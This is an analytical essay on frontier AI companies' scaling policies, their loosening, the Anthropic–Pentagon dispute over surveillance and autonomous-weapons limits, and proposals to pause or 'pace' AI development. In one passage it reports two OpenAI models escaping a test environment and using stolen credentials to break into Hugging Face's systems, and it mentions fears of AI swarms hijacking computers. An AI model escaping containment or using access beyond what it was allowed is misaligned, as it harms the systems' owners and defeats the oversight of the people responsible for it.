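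Campos also objected to the name. "Responsible scaling" assumes that scaling will continue, whereas the general international standard on risk management lists declining to start an activity, or stopping it, as ways to treat a risk. He proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead, and wanted each policy to begin with a warning that its authors could not show it was sufficient and that governments should not adopt it as law.

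Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI start-up Conjecture and wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, were harsher in *Lying is cowardice not strategy*. They accused people in AI safety of endorsing the policies much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that a saner world would stop. As a result, they wrote, people had repeatedly told them that theirs was a minority view and that there was an acceptable way to continue. Joe Collman, quoted in *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies*, did not make that accusation but also argued that a stop was much less likely if most people with influence didn't even realise it was the ideal.

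This is an allegation of co-optation, though it doesn't use the term. It is unusual because a safety advocate had designed the policy that was supposedly reducing the pressure. Leahy and Alfour's account is also one of the few direct reports of reduced pressure, though it comes from the people who felt they were losing.

METR edited its post in response to the criticism on 26 October 2023, the day after Campos's article appeared. It wrote that it did not intend the policies to replace regulation, and that some readers had feared it was offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano agreed that the policies were no substitute for regulation, but thought that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's made a pause more likely. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's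 post went further and thought that good policies enforced by a regulator could bring the risk below 5%.

Evan Hubinger had spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before joining Anthropic. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he welcomed the campaign for a pause but argued that it lacked a coherent policy position and that good scaling policies were a necessary first step. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic described its commitment to pause as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its scaling policy.

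Both sides were therefore arguing about whether companies would keep their promise to stop when their safeguards fell behind. If so, the policy gave campaigners part of what they wanted; otherwise, they had accepted a weaker demand and received very little in return.

### How other companies adapted the idea

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework eight months after Anthropic's. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

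| Date | Document | What it kept | What it changed or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1 | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and a pause | Allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Limits on both release and further development | Graded risk after safeguards, and added persuasion as a danger |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Thresholds and regular early-warning tests | Left the detailed response until after an alarm, with a halt as one option |
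| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Thresholds and, in the extreme, a duty not to develop or deploy | Let each company choose its own thresholds |
| February 2025 | Meta, Frontier AI Framework | A halt to development at the highest level of risk | Applied that level only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Thresholds and tests, with more on deceptive AI | Warned that its adoption of safeguards might depend on other companies |
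| February and August 2025 | xAI, draft and final risk frameworks | Named tests with numerical limits | Set limits on how a model answers more than on what it is able to do |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Thresholds and safeguards for the most dangerous abilities | Dropped persuasion and added a clause about rivals |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | Thresholds, as recommendations to the whole industry | Dropped the unilateral pause and added regular risk reports |

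The policies became less alike as they spread. Meta's test, whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, is much harder to meet than Anthropic's original test, whether the model substantially increased the risk. If two companies' models could each help someone make the same weapon, neither would meet Meta's test. xAI said it would release a model if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety helped create MASK and advises xAI, so an advocate had influence there too, but the limit still allows a model to lie in nearly half of cases.

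### Testing the race to the top

Scaling policies are the best available test of Amodei's theory that a careful company raises its rivals' standards, because the documents are dated and the companies had competitive reasons to watch one another. Anthropic (2026) claimed some success when it announced version 3 of its policy, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is true of OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took longer than the phrase suggests. Anthropic also said that some companies had copied its use of classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for signs of weapons work. Copying classifiers would be stronger evidence for the theory than publishing a similar document, because classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block innocent customers.

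The order of events fits Amodei's theory. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, an explainer from outside the companies, also says that Anthropic published first and that others followed with policies under different names. But METR was already consulting several parties about the idea in September 2023, so some of the similarity between the policies could come from a shared adviser rather than from companies imitating each other.

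Some evidence also supports Dubach's alternative explanation, pressure from governments. Britain asked the leading companies to describe their scaling policies before the Bletchley summit, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit began. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft on the day that summit opened. Competition for staff and customers gives a company little reason to time its safety policy to a summit, so the dates suggest that the later adopters were mainly meeting a deadline.

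Anthropic may still deserve some credit for the deadline. Officials find it easier to ask for something when one company has already done it, and METR had hoped voluntary policies would be practice for regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. That is real influence, but it came largely through governments, whereas Amodei's theory relies on competition.

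SaferAI, a nonprofit that Campos runs, rated the companies' risk management in July 2025. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and considered all of them weak. Campos was an early critic of responsible scaling policies, so low scores from his organisation are unsurprising, but his general opposition does less to explain why some companies scored higher than others.

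Competition can also lower standards. In early 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both made their promises depend partly on what other companies did, and Anthropic did the same a year later. Nobody has shown that Anthropic copied them. Karnofsky said in February 2026 that he had been pressing for the change for about a year, so he started around the time his company's two main rivals made theirs.

### The promises loosen

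Anthropic had been changing its policy since 2024. After the first year, Anthropic acknowledged several lapses in its version history (2026), which it thought posed minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one field it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin, because nobody could predict a model's abilities that precisely. Version 2, in October 2024, dropped the fixed margin and allowed more time between rounds of tests. SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5.

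Anthropic made two further changes shortly before the original promises would have taken effect. It had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it dropped that promise, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the weights. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time.

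Anthropic argued that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 came mostly from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards and very little from employees stealing model weights. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had reached that conclusion a year earlier, when nothing depended on it.

OpenAI's change was more explicit. In April 2025 it wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and that its own adjustment would not meaningfully increase that danger. It also promised to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions resemble METR's original escape clause, but OpenAI did not promise to admit that its work was no longer safe, as METR's clause would have required.

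In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

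Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has done at least as well. The promises do not cover a close race in which even one rival is careless. Stopping would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is also the one it gives as its reason for the change.

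Anthropic has also removed the 2023 footnote about other companies' models. It may now defend a decision to proceed partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger that rival models already pose. If it does, it must explain the comparison, describe its efforts to get governments to act, and obtain approval from its board and the trust.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected a model to pass a threshold clearly enough to persuade governments and rivals to act, but the results were ambiguous. By 2025 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It supported a long laboratory trial but still could not show that the risk was high. Second, the political mood had turned against regulation. Third, no single company could provide some of the safeguards that later models would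 need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Karnofsky was franker in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that a voluntary pause was "not a core goal" when he helped METR promote the policies. The aims were to make companies work harder on safeguards, to give regulators something to build on and to produce agreement about the risks. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

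Karnofsky's recollection is consistent with METR's escape clause, but it fits poorly with how others defended the policies at the time. Hubinger called them "pauses done right", and Anthropic singled out the pause when it wrote to the British government. Campaigners who dropped their objections because of those assurances would have reason to feel misled, even if Karnofsky never gave any.

Karnofsky also believes the old promise made Anthropic much better at blocking requests for help with weapons, because staff in many departments knew that the company had to meet a public standard. But if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its rules would have required it to slow down or stop, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models had not crossed them, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable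 calls. Two weeks before version 3, Anthropic had decided that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that it was becoming harder to be sure.

Karnofsky favoured the change, but his testimony also supports the critics' case. He concluded that a company will assess its models more honestly if a bad result doesn't oblige it to stop. Someone who shared Campos's view could equally conclude that companies should not assess their own models. Version 3 goes a little way towards that. It requires outside review of a risk report when the report covers a sufficiently advanced model and omits important information, although in February Anthropic said that none of its models yet met the condition. Anthropic and OpenAI later proposed placing evaluators inside the companies.

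Karnofsky also doubted that any leading company would pause significantly because of such a policy, so he saw little harm in admitting it. OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models later in 2026 suggests that companies will sometimes stop on their own, at least for a while. But Karnofsky thought that a company that made the promise only to look good would abandon it as soon as keeping it became expensive. If so, the promises of 2023 were weak signals of commitment, because a company could get credit for them at once and revise the terms before having to give anything up.

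### What METR and the campaigners got

METR got much of what it asked for. Companies test for dangerous abilities and publish the results, and several governments now require them to have a framework. Few companies besides Anthropic use METR's name for the idea, but METR's five questions shaped documents across the industry. METR's largest loss was on the fourth question, whether a company will pause when its safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky acknowledges that no regulation has come close to requiring a pause.

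Leahy and the others who wanted a stop got very little, and if their account of 2023 is right, the policies also made their demand look extreme. For them, the episode meets both parts of the definition of co-optation. But no government was close to imposing a pause in 2023, so governments might not have imposed one even if METR had never proposed an alternative.

Anthropic has since revised version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times. In April 2026, after readers questioned the wording, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where its promises did not require a pause. Anthropic said this had always been true, and the sentence remains in the July version. The Center for AI Safety was not reassured, and later cited the loss of the original promise in its case against the company.

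## OpenAI and Anthropic's limits on military use

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's looser scaling policy took effect, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop two limits on military use of its model, Claude: no mass surveillance of Americans, and no fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic kept the limits and lost its Pentagon work. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, its larger rival OpenAI, which said it had the same limits, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

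Others proposed these limits before OpenAI or Anthropic did. Campaigners have wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons since at least 2013, and civil liberties groups have opposed mass surveillance for much longer. Anthropic wanted a weaker limit on autonomous weapons than the campaigners did. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's models were too unreliable for such weapons, but that the weapons "may prove critical for our national defense".

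### From the ultimatum to the apology

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI.

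At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

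Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The same day a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in using AI for either purpose, as DW reported. The immediate argument was therefore mainly about whether a supplier could write such limits into a contract, rather than about a planned operation. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest compromise included legal wording that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

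On 27 February, before the deadline, reporters obtained a memo in which Altman told OpenAI's staff that he had the same red lines as Anthropic. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) quoted him calling the dispute "an issue for the whole industry". He also told staff that OpenAI would see whether it could reach its own deal.

At 3:47 that afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had told staff the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in a contract. Altman announced the agreement within hours.

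OpenAI published some of the contract's wording on 28 February and amended it on 2 March. Altman admitted that the hurried deal had made the company look "opportunistic and sloppy", according to TechCentral.ie.

The Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here". The same day The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February. In it he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, insulted OpenAI's employees. Amodei apologised the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), explaining that he had written the memo within hours of Trump's announcement.

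### The wording

Anthropic's public statements describe its two exceptions, whereas OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes clauses from its contract.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance, even where the law allows it | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the laws it lists | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws", including with personal data bought from companies |
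| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires a human | No change |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Not one of the two exceptions | No taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | No change |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | May use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence | May use OpenAI's models if they follow the listed laws | Need a separate agreement |
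| Enforcement | The contract alone | OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff, plus a right to end the contract | No change |

Anthropic's limits were contractual, so they applied even to uses the law allowed. The first version of OpenAI's limits mostly committed the Pentagon to obeying existing law and its own policies.

Suppose the Pentagon bought the location records of a million Americans from a data broker and used a model to work out where each of them worshipped. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden this. Amodei had used such purchases as his example of surveillance that was legal only because the law had not caught up. Under OpenAI's wording of 28 February, the Pentagon could have argued that the search was not "unconstrained" because it was lawful and had a defined purpose. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March, made four days after Amodei described the practice, closes much of that gap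 by specifically covering the tracking of people with purchased data.

The amendment still forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. One of Anthropic's objections was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended. The Pentagon's promise about intelligence agencies such as the NSA is less certain than the surveillance clause, because OpenAI quoted no contract wording for it and said only that the Pentagon had "affirmed" it.

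The amendment "does not address autonomous weapons concerns, nor does it claim to" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's clause on these weapons relies partly on a 2023 Pentagon directive, which sets conditions for them but does not ban them. If Pentagon policy allowed a weapon to attack without human approval, the clause would not forbid using OpenAI's model to direct it.

OpenAI said the contract tied the Pentagon to current law and policy, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published weapons clause supports this because it includes the directive's date. The surveillance clauses include no dates, though other parts of the contract might. Fortune reported that independent analysts and some OpenAI staff wanted outside lawyers to read the whole contract.

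### OpenAI's case and the case against it

OpenAI argued that its protections were better than Anthropic's because it could enforce them. It would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and its engineers and safety researchers would work alongside the government. It said fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract did not allow.

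Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions were "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a use it had forbidden. An unenforceable ban on mass surveillance may protect people less than a narrower ban with a working filter.

But OpenAI's filters can only help if OpenAI is free to block lawful requests. It said it kept "full discretion" over its safety systems, while the contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes". The published clauses do not settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. The cloud argument is also incomplete, since a model in a data centre could choose targets for a weapon that stayed connected to it.

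OpenAI also said it wanted to calm the dispute. It asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to resolve matters with Anthropic, and it opposed the supply chain designation. If the Pentagon had done as OpenAI asked, Anthropic could have kept its government work on terms that OpenAI considered safe.

Critics thought that OpenAI had taken both Anthropic's language and its contract. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reported that Altman was already negotiating when he publicly backed limits on autonomous weapons, though he had told his staff that he wanted a deal. The more serious complaint is that the deal weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Axios had pointed out that the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Claude if other companies joined Altman in holding to the same limits. OpenAI gave the Pentagon a replacement by accepting "all lawful purposes", the terms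 that Anthropic had refused. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi called that phrase "highly unusual language" for such a contract.

The Pentagon had a reason other than weaker limits to prefer OpenAI's approach. Michael told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call them "in real time" for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Anthropic apparently meant this as a concession, but a commander would not want to wait for a company's answer during an operation.

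The dispute is closer to accommodation than to co-optation. Anthropic was pressing the Pentagon for terms that only the Pentagon could grant, but OpenAI probably still reduced that pressure. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that Anthropic and the Pentagon had almost agreed on wording by then, so the differences may have been smaller than either company's supporters believed.

### Two courts, two answers

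The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In their rulings, the courts disagreed about why the government acted.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under the first law, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that this definition did not fit Anthropic, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because they had considered declaring Claude essential, kept negotiating after the designation, and since discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whichever company it liked.

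The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority decided Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if the company meant no harm. The court also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought Hegseth was responding to the failed negotiations.

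Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The majority's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, which trains its models to refuse some requests and whose filters would give it more control during a military operation than Anthropic ever had. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) disagreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or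 decline its business, but that the military cannot plan around a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses.

In November, a think tank aligned with Trump also cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI as an argument against the company when it urged the court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government also objected to a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings before. The second designation stands until the full court rehears the case and rules for Anthropic.

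### Whose reputation rose

Anthropic's reputation seems to have risen in the days after Altman claimed the same position, at least among people following the dispute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Amodei had won "a legion of fans" and Claude "a flood of new users". Semafor reported that supporters chalked encouraging messages outside the company's headquarters.

The response from OpenAI's own employees is more telling, because they had reason to defend their employer. Hvylya reported that nearly 100 of them signed an open letter supporting the two limits within hours of Altman's announcement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* records that employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. OpenAI had claimed the same principles but still had to amend its contract within three days. Anthropic seems to have kept the credit for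 the limits, as a small party does when a rival copies its position late.

It is harder to say how much of this Altman caused, because his memo became public on the same day that Trump attacked Anthropic, and many people may have been reacting to Trump. New users may have just been curious about a company in the news. Only polling from before and after that day could show whether the wider public had come to associate these limits with Anthropic.

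After the memo leaked, Anthropic lost some of what it had gained. Semafor reported that the White House had been looking for a way to de-escalate until the memo appeared. Amodei's own words about his rival and the president caused the damage, and OpenAI's claim to share his limits contributed little.

Anthropic's standing within the administration had already collapsed and has not fully recovered. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said Anthropic prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two exceptions in the court record.

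The refusal was a costly signal, because Amodei already knew about both threats when he made it and the company had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported that Anthropic has since estimated its lost business in the billions. That estimate doesn't subtract whatever the new users were worth.

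Civil liberties groups that had opposed mass surveillance long before either company existed benefited from the dispute, because OpenAI's contract now restricts the use of purchased data to track Americans, a practice they had campaigned against for years. Campaigners against autonomous weapons got no comparable change, and neither company had asked for the permanent ban they wanted.

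## From calls to pause to company calls to "pace" development

The companies offered less than campaigners had asked for on slowing AI development, as they did on autonomous weapons. Between 2023 and 2025, campaigners asked companies and governments to stop certain kinds of work. In 2026, the companies' employees, and then their chief executives, proposed to "pace" that work.

### What the campaigners wanted to stop

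The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Other AI research could continue.

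The signatories wanted companies to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who had registered his AI company, xAI, that month. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have done part of what the letter asked without agreeing to it.

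PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wanted governments to sign an open-ended treaty halting the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until people knew how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency would police the treaty.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second statement, this time calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

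The second statement called for more than the first, but it was harder to apply. Under the first, anyone could have told whether a company was training a model larger than GPT-4. The second depends on when a company has started to develop superintelligence, which has no agreed measure, so a company could keep training ever more capable models and say that none of them counted.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2014 research plan consisted mostly of abstract technical questions, has since tried to supply the missing detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its technical governance team propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and the more dangerous kinds of research. People could keep using today's safe applications. Much of the plan covers verification because the governments involved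 do not trust one another.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026).

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
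| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Senior leaders signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Almost half the signatories were from Anthropic, even though Google employs many times more people. Most Google employees, however, do not build AI models.

The letter appeared soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that the models then used stolen credentials and other methods to get into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Even so, the letter did not ask anyone to stop work. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signatories and told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

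thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the drafting for this reason. The letter separated preparing for a future intervention from demanding one now, and it separated "pacing" from the older words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". He would have gone somewhat further himself, but thought that a stronger letter would have lost signatures. The Center for AI Safety had made the same trade in 2023, when it left every remedy out of its extinction statement.

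### Amodei takes up the word

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports his warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, complained that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Coxon had signed the July letter, but he now wanted an actual pause.

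Amodei published his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September, within days of Coxon's resignation. He argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

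Amodei's essay did not mention Coxon. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compared the two men's arguments and found the same diagnosis in both. The one difference it found was that Amodei did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Amodei had already signed a letter about pacing in July, so the resignation probably affected the essay's timing more than its content.

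Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

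He also argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023. Nobody could say what companies would do with the extra time, because the models of the day could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well. He thought studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he argued, offered so much to learn from that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

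This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter did say how the time should be used. Companies were to write common safety rules and submit to independent audit, and governments were to catch up. Amodei left out the pause but adopted much of what it was meant to achieve. His first two steps also consist of independent checks and common standards, and he too wanted more time for public deliberation.

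Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the essay. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, Musk recirculated a suggestion that companies should examine one another's models before release, and Hassabis connected the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". An article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back.

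### The second essay and OpenAI's memo

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out five principles that Amodei proposed on 30 November for a law covering the leading AI companies. Companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the authorities could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Every leading company would have to admit evaluators. A company would wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

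The last principle comes closest to what campaigners had asked for, since it would let an official halt a training run against a company's wishes. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei suggested no figures for the thresholds and left them to a qualified agency, whereas the 2023 letter had named a model as its threshold.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not.

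The first reason applies only to a pause that excludes China, whereas MIRI's proposal depends on including it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, he disagrees with the campaigners about diplomacy; if not, they disagree about whether people know how to build such systems safely, which a treaty would not settle. thezvi also found no explanation of how Amodei would find out if he was wrong about safety.

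Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement a few hours after the essay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which would slow development, such limits would cap how capable the systems become. The proposal also assumes that somebody will build superintelligence, which the October 2025 statement would have prohibited.

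The table sets the campaigners' demands beside the July letter, Amodei's proposals and the steps that Anthropic took by itself.

| Proposal | Who must act | What stops | For how long | On what condition | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies use the time to write shared safety rules | Governments, if laboratories refuse |
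| PauseAI, from 2023 | Governments, by treaty | Training the most powerful general systems | No end date | Lifted once people can build them safely and control them democratically | An international agency |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody named | Developing superintelligence | No end date | Lifted after scientific consensus and strong public support | Nobody named |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A coalition led by the US and China | Training above a certain scale, and dangerous research | No end date | Lifted once development can proceed without the risks | The member states |
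| Employees' letter, July 2026 | AI companies, with outside support | Nothing yet | No set period | A later need to slow down | Left for later |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | AI companies, then governments | Nothing outright, but capabilities improve more slowly | No set period | Companies take enough time to make models safe | Evaluators, and governments if they require it |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Leading AI companies | Using a much more capable model to improve the next one | 60 to 90 days | An agency may extend the wait | A regulator |
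| | | Training or deploying a model with inadequate safeguards | No set period | Lifted once the safeguards match the model's abilities | A regulator |
| Anthropic's own steps, November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment | Anthropic |
| | | Using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days | Safety and security work may continue | Anthropic |

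### What a waiting period would limit

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He worries about a loop in which each model builds a better one without human involvement. He writes that no model can do this yet, but one may be able to soon. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems.

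Suppose a company has to wait *W* days after training a model before using it to improve the next one. Even if AI could do all the research and training instantly, the company could produce at most 365 / *W* generations of models a year. A 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four.

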